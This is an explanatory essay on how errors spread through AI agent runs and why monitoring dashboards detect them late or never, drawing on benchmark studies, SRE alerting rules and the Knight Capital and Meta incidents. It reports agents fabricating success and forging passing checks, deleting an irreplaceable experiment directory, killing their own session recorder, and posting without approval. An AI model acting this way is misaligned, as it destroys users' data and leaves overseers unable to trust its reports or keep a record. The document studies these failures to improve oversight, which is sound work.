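Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models would stop the spread. *Position* (2026) argues that the arrangement of agents matters more than the size of their models. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost nothing, while small ones stayed more independent. It attributes this to larger models writing more persuasive justifications, which other agents then accept. But the strongest detector that Singh and Pawar tested found 87.0% of errors at the first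 stage, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4o. Both results can be true, because a model told to look for errors may find many that it would accept from another agent while doing its own task.

### Chains, hubs and independent agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures, which secondary accounts often repeat, do not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

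The April 2026 version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using nine models from 2025 or earlier. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, agents work alone and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized group, a coordinator assigns work and reviews the results. In a peer-to-peer group, agents debate each other. A hybrid group has a coordinator and some peer-to-peer debate. All five arrangements had the same total reasoning budget.

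Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. At the task level, it is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. At the trace level, it is the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in each run's record. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Turns per task | Trace-level amplification |
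|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The relative failure rates here are calculated from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues give their own range of about 1.1 to 1.3. Either way, independent agents failed only modestly more often than one agent. A factor of 17.2 would be impossible because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

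The confusion is understandable, because the study's abstract states that independent agents "amplify errors 17.2×" without defining amplification. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines it as a ratio of failure probabilities and then cites the study's figures of 17.2 and 4.4. It also proves that, for independent subtasks, this ratio cannot exceed the number of agents, and the data behind Kim's main analysis had at most four agents.

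Even as a measure of extra work, the 17.2 figure is hard to interpret. Independent agents do not communicate, and Kim and colleagues record a 0% coordination failure rate for them. Trace-level amplification also had no significant effect on success once their statistical model accounted for other factors (p = 0.66). Choosing an arrangement based on this number would be unwise.

The task matters far more. In financial analysis, where agents can research revenue, costs and the market separately, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a Minecraft planning task, where each move depends on the previous ones, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The agents in those groups used much of their budget passing on information that a single agent would already have had.

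Review by a coordinator caught some errors. Agents under a coordinator failed to use information established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for a single agent. Numerical errors that built up through rounding or unit conversion fell from 20.9–24.1% with a single agent to 18.3% with a coordinator, but rose to 26.4% in the hybrid. Yet agents under a coordinator solved no more tasks overall than a single agent, probably because coordination used budget that they needed for the tasks.

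A coordinator is also a dangerous place for an error to start. In one framework with a star arrangement, Xie and colleagues found that a false notice planted with the coordinator infected 100% of the system, while one planted with a worker infected 9.7%. In a second framework, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The coordinator filters what workers send it, but it also passes its own errors on to them. Its plan and instructions are therefore the most valuable things to check in this kind of group.

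### Errors traced through 95 failed runs

Planted errors are easy to follow but may not behave like real ones. Wang and colleagues, whose account of the Turner run appeared earlier, also traced errors that arose naturally in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest error that contributed to the failure and recorded each time a later step reused the wrong state.

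These errors travelled a median of five hops, with a range of two to eight. A hop is any reuse of the wrong state, so five hops may not involve five different agents. Usually, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and someone then acted on it. The failure became visible after a median of 8.5 steps when an agent had misread an observation, compared with 5 when it had invented a fact.

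Some runs went wrong at the first handoff. In ten of them, all from a system called CaptainAgent, the manager garbled the task description or replaced it with a different one before passing it to its team, so the team worked on a question the user had not asked. This is the same coordinator problem as in the star experiments, except that nobody planted the error here.

A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well its labels agree with human labels made under the same protocol. They compared the step it marked as the first mistake with existing human labels of the decisive error in 88 runs, and 59% were within one step of the human label. This is only a partial check, because the first mistake and the decisive error can be different steps.

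The sample is also limited. Wang and colleagues annotated 96 of the 203 available records, in batches rather than at random, and set aside one whose final answer was correct. All but seven of the remaining runs came from a single public collection, and the tasks were questions and programming problems in sandboxes. In more than half of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, the harness supplied the final answer after a content filter stopped the coordinating agent.

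Every run in the sample failed, so the hop counts cover only errors that got through. They are not enough to calculate *R*, which would also require tracing the errors that other agents caught or ignored in successful runs.

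## How long an error stays fixable and when it becomes visible

Some errors are still easy to fix after they have spread a long way, while others ruin a run within a step. In the timing condition, *H* is the time until nobody can undo the harm. For the agent's own task, *H* ends when the run can no longer recover. *Failure as a Process*, the July 2026 study that includes the case of the agent in the wrong directory, measures this time in steps.

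### Three points in a failed run

The *decisive error* is the one that caused the failure. Annotators identify it in hindsight, and it may not be the first mistake, because the agent may have repaired earlier ones. *Lock-in* is the point after which annotators see no way for the agent to recover correctly. The *first visible sign* is the first output that reveals the error, such as a failed test.

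The *fix window* is the number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in. The *observability lag* is the number of steps from lock-in to the first visible sign. If the lag is negative, the sign appeared before lock-in, while the agent could still recover.

In the wrong-directory run, GPT-5 had to find a git repository (a folder whose changes the program git tracks) and build a website in it. At step 2 it ran a command to find the folder and move there. The move failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. The lack of a message would make sense if the search found nothing, because the command would then have stayed in the current folder. At step 6 the agent tried to create a branch, again saw no output, and began building the site in the wrong folder, where it wrote every page without an error. At step 23 it tried to add the finished site to the repository, and git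 reported that there was no repository there.

The fix window was therefore four steps, or just under a minute at the Turner run's pace of 13.5 seconds a step. The observability lag was 17 steps, or nearly four minutes.

The study covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. The runs used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, then two people independently read the whole run and settled every label. No combination of model and harness solved more than 45% of the tasks. Current agents would probably fail less often, and perhaps in different ways. The study left out runs that crashed or timed out, which may have removed some of the longest failures.

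### Why the median fix window is only one step

The table shows where the three points fell in a typical failed run.

| | Median step | Time since the start, at 13.5 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 | 1 min 35 s |
| Lock-in | about 12 | 2 min 42 s |
| First visible sign | about 16 | 3 min 36 s |
| End of the run | 27 | 6 min 5 s |

The median fix window is one step, or 13.5 seconds, although these figures seem to leave five steps, or just over a minute, for a repair. The difference between two medians can differ from the median of the differences. For example, three runs might have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 15 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 16. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 10, 1 and 1 steps long, so their median is one.

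The recovery window varies widely. In 39.1% of failed runs, the decisive error left no step for recovery. In 43.9%, the window was at least three steps, or about 40 seconds, and in 239 runs (20%) it was more than ten steps, or over two minutes.

Nobody can receive, understand and decide a case in 13.5 seconds. But the window for fixing an error is measured in steps, so pausing the agent gives a person more time, at least where only the agent's own actions make things worse. Detecting the error in time is harder. In the study, a monitor checking unfinished runs rarely flagged a failure before lock-in.

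The study also reports that visible signs appear around ten steps after the decisive error. This figure again compares medians, so the lag in any one run could be much shorter or longer. The median for the first visible sign also leaves out runs that never showed one.

### Lock-in does not mean that rescue was impossible

The study calls errors after lock-in "empirically unrecoverable", but the annotators saw each run only once, so the lack of a recovery doesn't prove that none was possible. In the git run, a person who read the message at step 23 could probably have moved the finished pages into the right folder with a few commands. The run counts as locked in 17 steps earlier only because this agent never moved them.

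Some failed runs succeed when they are replayed, even without a correction. *MASIF* (2026) restored failed runs of multi-agent systems to the point just before a suspect step, then replayed them with that step either unchanged or corrected. In one system working on maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded with the step unchanged, and correcting it gave no clear further benefit. In four other configurations, substantially more runs succeeded with the correction than with replay alone.

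A different agent may also succeed where the first one failed. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.5% on 267 tasks that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had failed for lack of capability. Those tasks were clearly solvable, but we can't tell from this score whether anyone could have saved the small model's half-finished work.

### Restarting an agent from points in its failed runs

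A stronger test is to restart the same agent many times from the same point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with 47 failed software repairs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They rebuilt the exact state of the agent's computer after a given step, gave the agent its earlier messages and let it continue with whatever remained of a 100-step limit. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates

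*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(success | *h*ₜ, 100 − *t* steps left)

where *h*ₜ is everything that happened up to step *t*. Each failed run needed an average of 331 continuations.

The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the chance of success stayed below 15%, with statistical confidence. If all 24 continuations from a step failed, for example, the upper bound on the chance of success was 10%. This is stronger evidence than one failed run, but it applies only to that agent with that many steps left.

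The largest drop in *V* came a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return came a median of six steps after that drop, and at least 30 steps after it in about a quarter of runs. These windows are longer than those in the July study, but the two studies are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, because an agent can't lose its chance of success on a task it can never solve. They also measured from the largest drop, which may not be the error an annotator would choose.

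In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss. In one of these runs, the agent correctly confirmed a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib but then decided that the cause was in a different part of the code. At that step it only ran a harmless file search, but 9 of 32 continuations succeeded before the step and none of 32 did after it.

In the other 30 runs the chance of success fell in several drops, so it would be misleading to call any single step the decisive error. In one such run, the agent was repairing the algebra library SymPy and still succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5. It then pursued a wrong theory of the bug and reached the point of no return at step 28, six steps before it applied its wrong fix.

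In 40 runs, the agent saw an explicit failure signal, such as a failing test, after its first edit to the code. By a count from the run-by-run results, 24 of the 40 had already passed the point of no return by then, and the median lag across all 40 was about seven steps. The signal came too late in 18 of the 23 runs where the agent finished and submitted its work, but in only 6 of the 17 where it used up all 100 steps, probably because those runs became hopeless partly by running out of steps.

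Most of these failed runs were also lost before the failure became visible, which supports the July study's main claim with a newer model and a better method. The evidence is still a small set of runs on one kind of work. A second, weaker model from the same family showed an equally early drop, but 58% of its continuations ran out of steps, so its results are less informative about when the task itself was lost.

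### Errors that come later, and labels that disagree

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) labelled 486 failed runs of customer-service and coding tasks and found that the error responsible for the failure often came in the middle of the run or later. They explain that agents in these tasks first gather information, by questioning the customer or reading the code, before making the decisions that matter. Operators should therefore be wary of a rule such as "check the agent at step 7".

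A better time to check may be just before the agent acts on what it has read. In 35 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent usually had the wrong idea before it changed any code, so a reviewer who looks only at edits would often notice it late.

In long runs, an agent can keep working for many steps after an error. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, for *LongRCA Bench*. The decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. They caution that these counts measure later activity, not the time until the failure became visible. In one run, a travel-planning agent mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the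 lodging total, so the final plan still contained the wrong price.

These labels are less certain than the medians make them look. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators labelling the same run chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Agreement was much higher in *Failure as a Process*, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for all three points. Some of the difference is because its runs were shorter and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. But its two annotators may also have agreed because both started from the same draft by Claude. The *LongRCA Bench* annotators had model-written summaries for navigation, but no suggested answer.

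### What causes decisive errors

The July study also sorted decisive errors by their cause.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a reasonable approach but failing to carry it out | 8.8% |
| An outside obstacle | 8.8% |
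| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed, or could have looked it up, but misused it. *Failure as a Process* calls these errors epistemic. They were the largest group overall, although their share ranged from 44% to 80% across combinations of model and harness. Epistemic errors can be hard to distinguish from errors caused by a lack of knowledge. In the git run, for example, an agent that knew more about the command line might have checked where it was.

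In a typical epistemic error, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder, /srv/shared. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error because sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command was to create the folder and, only if that worked, use sudo for another job. The same sudo error came back, so the folder must have existed by then. The agent still believed it couldn't create the folder, so it built a copy elsewhere and set all the access rules there. Its last check showed the correct rules on the copy instead of on /srv/shared.

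A person could have corrected this agent with one sentence. Reports from people who work with agents suggest that such help is common. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. Of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76% moved forward because a person helped and 23% because the agent recovered on its own. People mostly added context, clarified the request, diagnosed the problem or changed the method, and took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. The participants were relying on memory, and only 1% of the difficulties remained unsolved, so they may have recalled successes more readily than failures.

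### How successful runs recover

Successful runs contain plenty of errors. In the July study, 71% of them recovered from at least one.

Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and found 331 errors besides the ones that caused the failures. The agents later repaired 61.9% of these, and another 6.6% did no harm because nothing depended on them. An agent can therefore fix most of its errors and still fail because of one it leaves in place.

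Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones, or about 68 seconds compared with 2 minutes 42 seconds at 13.5 seconds a step. *Failure as a Process* suggests that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. A five-step limit would be too strict, because up to half of the successful repairs took longer. Failed repairs are also longer partly because an agent that hasn't solved its problem keeps trying. Still, it is reasonable to question the diagnosis when a repair runs unusually long.

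An agent can look busy and even careful long after its run has gone wrong. Only 18% of failed runs stopped quickly after lock-in. In 24%, the agent saw that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong cause, for a median of 21 more steps. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after lock-in. In other runs, the agent repeated an approach that had already failed, ran checks that could no longer change the result, or claimed success on false evidence.

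Recovering quickly from an error seems to help. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), agents that operate programs through their screens succeeded in 25.9% of runs if they got back on track within three decisions of going wrong, and in 12.8% if they did not. The comparison matches runs by task, instructions, timing and earlier progress, but it can't match them by how hard the error was to fix, and hard errors may cause both the slow recovery and the failure. Even when agents recovered every time they went off track, only 31% of runs succeeded.

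Successful and failed runs in the July study differed most in how agents responded to signs of error. Such signs appeared about equally often in both (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one before lock-in, the point where recovery becomes impossible, in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed runs. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because successful runs have no lock-in and a response at any point counts. In failed runs, only responses before lock-in count, and many signs had not yet appeared by then. The gap is large enough that agents probably do differ in how they use warnings, but part of it comes from when the warnings arrived.

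### Evidence that was present but not used

A run's record can contain a warning that has no effect. Wang and colleagues traced errors from hop to hop in 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those 68, the contradicting evidence was already there when the error occurred.

Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. One agent assigned to verify facts about gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In another 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. These 60 runs are the 88% in which an agent had the evidence and none acted on it.

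The remedy depends on whether an agent noticed the evidence or it was only present in the record. For the 41 runs, it might help to have another model or a person read the record and point out the contradiction. In the 19, an agent had already pointed it out, so another warning would add little unless someone had the power to stop the work. The division is approximate, since an agent may notice evidence and take account of it without mentioning it.

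The share with unused evidence need not conflict with the July study's finding that only 4.1% of decisive errors came from continuing despite contrary evidence. The July figure covers only what triggered the decisive error, while Wang and colleagues counted any contradiction up to the point where the failure became visible. For example, an agent can make an unfounded assumption at step 7 and meet the evidence against it at step 10. This would count as a false assumption in the July study and as unused evidence in Wang and colleagues' study.

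The 72% also needs some caution. Claude labelled these runs and judged what counted as a contradiction after reading each one to the end, when the error was easier to see than it had been for the agents. There were no successful runs for comparison.

In 34 of the 95 runs, the agent responded to a suspected problem but never completely removed the wrong state. Typically, it changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often repairs fail.

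According to *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, feedback can lead to a repair only if it reaches the model and points to a correction the agent is allowed to make, and only if the agent can fix the error without starting again. The git message at step 23 probably met all these conditions, but the agent in the shared-folder run had a less direct clue. The repeated sudo error proved that the folder existed, but a reader had to work out what the command had done to see this.

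In the remaining 27 runs, nothing in the record contradicted the error before the failure. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes one way this can happen. An agent uses the right tool to refund the right charge in the right amount, and the system confirms the refund, but the agent never established that the customer was entitled to it. To catch this, a reviewer has to ask what evidence is missing and find it.

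## Why monitoring dashboards report late or not at all

A warning in a run's record helps only if an operator sees it. A dashboard may show the warning after the fix window has closed, which is a problem of *delay*. It may also miss the error entirely because it measures something the error doesn't change. This is *blindness*, and faster monitoring doesn't fix it.

### From a wrong step to an alert

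Suppose a company completes 1,000 agent runs an hour with almost no failures, until a change to one of the tools makes 5% of runs fail. In the first failed run, the agent makes its decisive error at step 7 and finishes at step 27, which are the medians in *Failure as a Process*. The table traces how the on-call engineer learns of that failure, assuming each step takes 13.5 seconds, as in the Turner run.

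| Stage | Time taken | Time since the error |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends and the harness records a failure | 4 min 30 s | 4 min 30 s |
| The harness sends its records, once a minute | up to 1 min | 5 min 30 s |
| The monitoring system recalculates the failure rate, once a minute | up to 1 min | 6 min 30 s |
| The failure rate over the last hour crosses the alert threshold | 17 min 17 s | 23 min 47 s |
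| The engineer reads the alert | 5 min | 28 min 47 s |

The total delay is nearly 29 minutes, in which an agent could take 128 steps. Of that, 17 minutes come from a widely used alert rule. The two one-minute intervals and the five minutes of reading time are assumptions, and real systems can be much faster or slower.

The first run ended 24 minutes before the engineer heard about it, and about 20 runs have failed since. An alert on a failure rate can therefore protect later runs, but it rarely comes in time to help the run that triggered it.

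The first delay grows with the length of the run. A dashboard that counts only finished runs would have left out the Turner run for as long as its agent was waiting, and would show no problem even if hundreds of agents were stuck the same way. Operators can avoid this delay by counting errors at each step, but only if something in the step looks like an error.

### How a burn-rate alert works

The alert rule comes from Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in its workbook for engineers who keep online services running. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The 0.1% that may fail is the *error budget*. The *burn rate* is how fast the service uses up this budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

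Google recommends paging an engineer when the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. At that point the service has used 2% of its monthly error budget. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, lists the same values, so they are probably typical.

Google's *How to alert on SLOs* gives the time until such an alert fires as

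*T* = ((1 − target) / error ratio) × window × burn rate

where the error ratio is the share of requests that fail. With a 99.9% target, a one-hour window and an error ratio of 5%,

*T* = (0.001 / 0.05) × 60 minutes × 14.4 = 17.3 minutes

or about 77 agent steps.

With a budget of 0.1%, a burn rate of 14.4 means a failure rate of 1.44%. The alert compares the average failure rate over the last hour with this threshold. Suppose traffic is steady and the failure rate jumps from zero to 5%. After five minutes, the hourly average is only 0.42%, because the hour still includes 55 minutes without failures. It reaches 1.44% after 17.3 minutes. The five-minute window adds no delay, because its average passes the threshold within a minute and a half. It is there to switch the alert off soon after the failures stop.

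At 1,000 runs an hour, about 14 runs have failed by the time the alert fires, whether 5% or 50% of runs are failing. A higher failure rate only makes the alert fire sooner. If the agents can move money or delete files, those failures could be 14 separate incidents, whereas 14 failed requests to a website may mean that 14 people reload a page.

Faster rules can raise more false alarms. Google describes one that fires whenever the average error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. It would report a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but it could also send 144 alerts a day about a service that was still meeting its target. Requiring the rate to stay high for a set time before the alert fires removes many false alarms, but the timer restarts whenever the rate dips below the threshold. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten and never sets off the alert,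 although each outage uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget.

### Agents are not web services

A burn rate of 14.4 suits a service with a 99.9% success target, which few agents come close to meeting. It corresponds to a failure rate of 72% with a 95% target, and to an impossible 144% with a 90% target. Google warns about the 90% case because even a total outage would use only 1.4% of the error budget in an hour, so an alert set to fire at 2% could never do so.

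*How to alert on SLOs* shows the same effect in a small test. The test service had a 95% target over 28 days, which makes the burn rate for the one-hour alert 13.44, so 67.2% of requests had to fail to trigger the alert within an hour. A company that copied the standard settings and only lowered the target to a level its agents could meet would get no alert until most runs were failing.

An alert that fires when failures rise above their usual level needs a lot of runs to be reliable. Suppose 5% of runs normally fail and the alert fires when at least 10% do so in an hour. A company with 1,000 runs an hour would almost never get a false alarm. With 20 runs an hour, two failures are enough to trigger the alert, and that happens by chance in about 26% of hours.

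Google gives the example of a low-traffic service that gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% success target. One failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget, so it triggers an alert at once. Google adds that if each request is valuable and nobody retries it, even an immediate alert comes too late, because the failure has already happened. Many agent tasks are also valuable and not retried, so alerts on them come too late as well.

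One of Google's remedies is to monitor several small services as one, but this can hide a complete breakdown in one of them. If a refund agent handles 1% of a company's runs and fails every time, the combined failure rate is 1%, below the one-hour threshold of 1.44%. Another remedy is artificial traffic, which for agents would mean test tasks with known answers. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that only real users encounter. This seems a particular risk for agents, because their real tasks vary far more than any set of tests.

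### Failures that look like successes

All of these rules work only if something is counted as a failure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use were *silent failures*, meaning they ended on a step that annotators labelled correct.

The 84.1% is based on labels rather than dashboard output, and the labels count a sensible step as correct even if it was based on a false belief. Some of these runs may have produced many error messages before the end, which a dashboard could have counted. Others may have ended on a wrong step that caused no crash, which a dashboard that counted only crashes would also have missed. Still, the figure shows that an operator can learn little from seeing a run end normally.

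Checking runs for error messages is not much better, because signs of error were about equally common in the failed and successful runs of *Failure as a Process* (72% and 74%). If 5% of a company's runs fail and its agents show such signs at those rates, a run with at least one sign has a 4.9% chance of being a failure, which is no better than picking a run at random. The number, kind or timing of the messages may be more useful for detecting failures, but their presence alone is almost no help.

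Some dashboards instead rely on the agent to report whether it finished, which is unreliable because agents often don't detect their own mistakes. In the hidden-failures study, two judge models looked for any acknowledgement of the first mistake in the agent's later reasoning and found none in 38.5% of runs with a mistake. Agents that did detect the mistake had usually just received an error message. Without one, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

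An agent may also fabricate success, claiming results or completion and backing the claim with false evidence. *Failure as a Process* found this in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step. The study concludes that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause of it. The agent's reports to a dashboard therefore become least reliable once the run is beyond saving.

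The hidden-failures study found similar behaviour. Agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic test could expose them. These fabrication figures overlap with the silent failures to an unknown degree, so adding 26% to 84% could count some failures twice.

Even runs that complete their task can hide harm. An audit in the same study flagged 65 unsafe actions across its 2,518 runs, though the total is uncertain because the two judge models disagreed more about these actions than about anything else. None of the flagged actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, so the run counted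 as solved. A text search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

In another run, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the task still counted as solved. If recording software runs where the agent can stop it, the operator may lose the record when it matters most. If the dashboard calculates failures as a share of recorded runs, the missing run could even lower the reported failure rate.

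### The same alert with most failures hidden

Suppose again that 5% of runs fail, but the dashboard judges each run by its last step and therefore counts only 16% of the failures. The dashboard then shows a failure rate of 0.8%, which is below the one-hour burn-rate alert's threshold of 1.44%, so that alert never fires.

Google's full recommendation includes slower rules with lower thresholds. Some page an engineer, while others open a ticket for the next working day.

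| Rule | Failure rate that sets it off | Time to alert if every failure counts (5%) | Time to alert if 16% of failures count (0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page, 1-hour window | 1.44% | 17 min | Never |
| Page, 6-hour window | 0.6% | 43 min | 4 h 30 min |
| Ticket, 24-hour window | 0.3% | 1 h 26 min | 9 h |
| Ticket, 3-day window | 0.1% | 1 h 26 min | 9 h |

With all the rules in place, someone would learn of the problem after four and a half hours. By then, about 225 runs would have failed instead of 14, and an agent could have taken 1,200 steps. A company with only the one-hour rule would get no alert unless the true failure rate rose above about 9%.

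The 16% comes from benchmark runs with 2025 models, and a company's own share could be very different. The calculation also assumes that the agents had no visible failures before. But the multiplication works for any share, so a delay can grow from minutes to hours, or become infinite, even when no part of the monitoring system is slow.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

Few incidents have published times precise enough to test this account. One is the collapse of trading at Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012. It involved ordinary trading software and no AI, but the software acted quickly and without supervision. The details here come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

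Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had old code that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code.

Orders for pre-market trading triggered the first warnings. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails identified the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old code. They went out in real time, but Knight had not designed them as alerts. Staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on these before the market opened.

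When the market opened, the faulty server began sending orders continuously. According to the SEC's summary, the router sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Senior staff saw positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. But their main risk monitor had no automatic alerts and didn't display account limits, so the person watching had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. The monitor also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

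In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old code on those servers started sending faulty orders too.

In the timing condition, the time to detection *D* was 89 minutes because nobody read the warning that existed from the start. The time to decide and act, *A*, was up to 45 minutes more. The burn-rate formula includes neither, because it only covers the time until the alert fires. The earlier table assumed that the engineer took five minutes to read the alert, which Knight's experience suggests was optimistic.

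According to the SEC, Knight also had no adequate control for comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault within moments, whether or not anyone understood its cause.

### Two hours at Meta

The times for incidents with AI agents are less precise. In the March 2026 case at Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, citing an internal incident report, says the agent's unapproved action led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to employees without permission to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said "no user data was mishandled".

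Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, that the answer contained inaccurate information, and that a second employee followed it. Engineers then had access to the data for almost two hours. Meta told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that further checks by the employee would have prevented the exposure.

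If Meta's account is right, a dashboard for agents would have shown very little, because the agent only posted one answer on a forum and a person made the harmful change. Requiring approval before posting might have stopped the answer, but monitoring the agent's later actions would have found nothing. The error had passed from an agent to a person, much as errors pass between agents, and the place to look for it was the access permissions.

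The two hours are also hard to interpret. Srikumar and Nguyen describe them as the time before anyone caught the exposure. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* and Futurism describe them as the time the data was accessible, which would include any time spent on the repair. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, so people probably moved quickly once they knew. Most of the two hours may therefore have passed before anyone noticed the exposure, but none of these accounts establishes this.

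### Tracing runs and checking outcomes

Dashboards report errors late or miss them partly because operators choose to watch averages. Operators can instead record each run as it happens and apply rules to single steps, without waiting for an hourly average to move. If the harness sends its records once a minute and the monitoring system checks them once a minute, a rule on changes to user accounts would catch the Turner agent's renaming within two minutes, or about nine steps. If the harness applies the rule itself, it can do so before the next step.

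Outcome checks can catch failures that dashboards miss because they examine the result instead of the agent's report. For the Turner task, a check would test whether the repository had been copied and the server was running. In the hidden-failures study, such feedback helped most software runs recover from a first mistake, although the agents' own reasoning missed it in 76% of cases. The check has to run outside the agent's control because some agents forged a passing result.

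Suppose an outcome check catches 80% of failures in the company where 5% of runs fail. The dashboard then shows a 4% failure rate, and the one-hour alert fires after 22 minutes instead of never. But if the check also wrongly rejects 2% of good runs, the measured failure rate stays above the alert's 1.44% threshold even when nothing is wrong, and the alert is on all day. The company would then have to base its alert on the usual measured rate, which brings back the problem of having too few runs.

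Neither an outcome check nor a rule on single steps is enough alone. An outcome check happens only after the run ends, and it would have passed the agent that finished its project after deleting the experiment. A rule on single steps might have caught that deletion, but it can't detect when a series of sensible steps has produced the wrong answer. Other methods, such as using judge models, try to evaluate a whole run while it is still going.

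### What logging costs

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose AI agents take on new clients by verifying identities, fetching credit histories and flagging possible rule breaches. They argue that storing and processing logs of every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would be too expensive to be practical, though they give no cost figure.

An agent's harness typically sends the model the history of the run at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text and the harness logs every call in full, a run of 98 steps stores the first step's text 98 times, and the log ends up about 50 times as large as the final history. Storing only what is new at each step avoids the repetition, but someone must then reconstruct each input to see what the model received. Seeing that input matters for diagnosis because an agent may go wrong when its harness shortens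 or drops part of the history.

Besides money, another problem is that the bank's records are spread across several companies that don't share them, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out. They propose a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with rules on privacy and retention from the start. The bank's logs, for example, would contain identity documents and credit histories.

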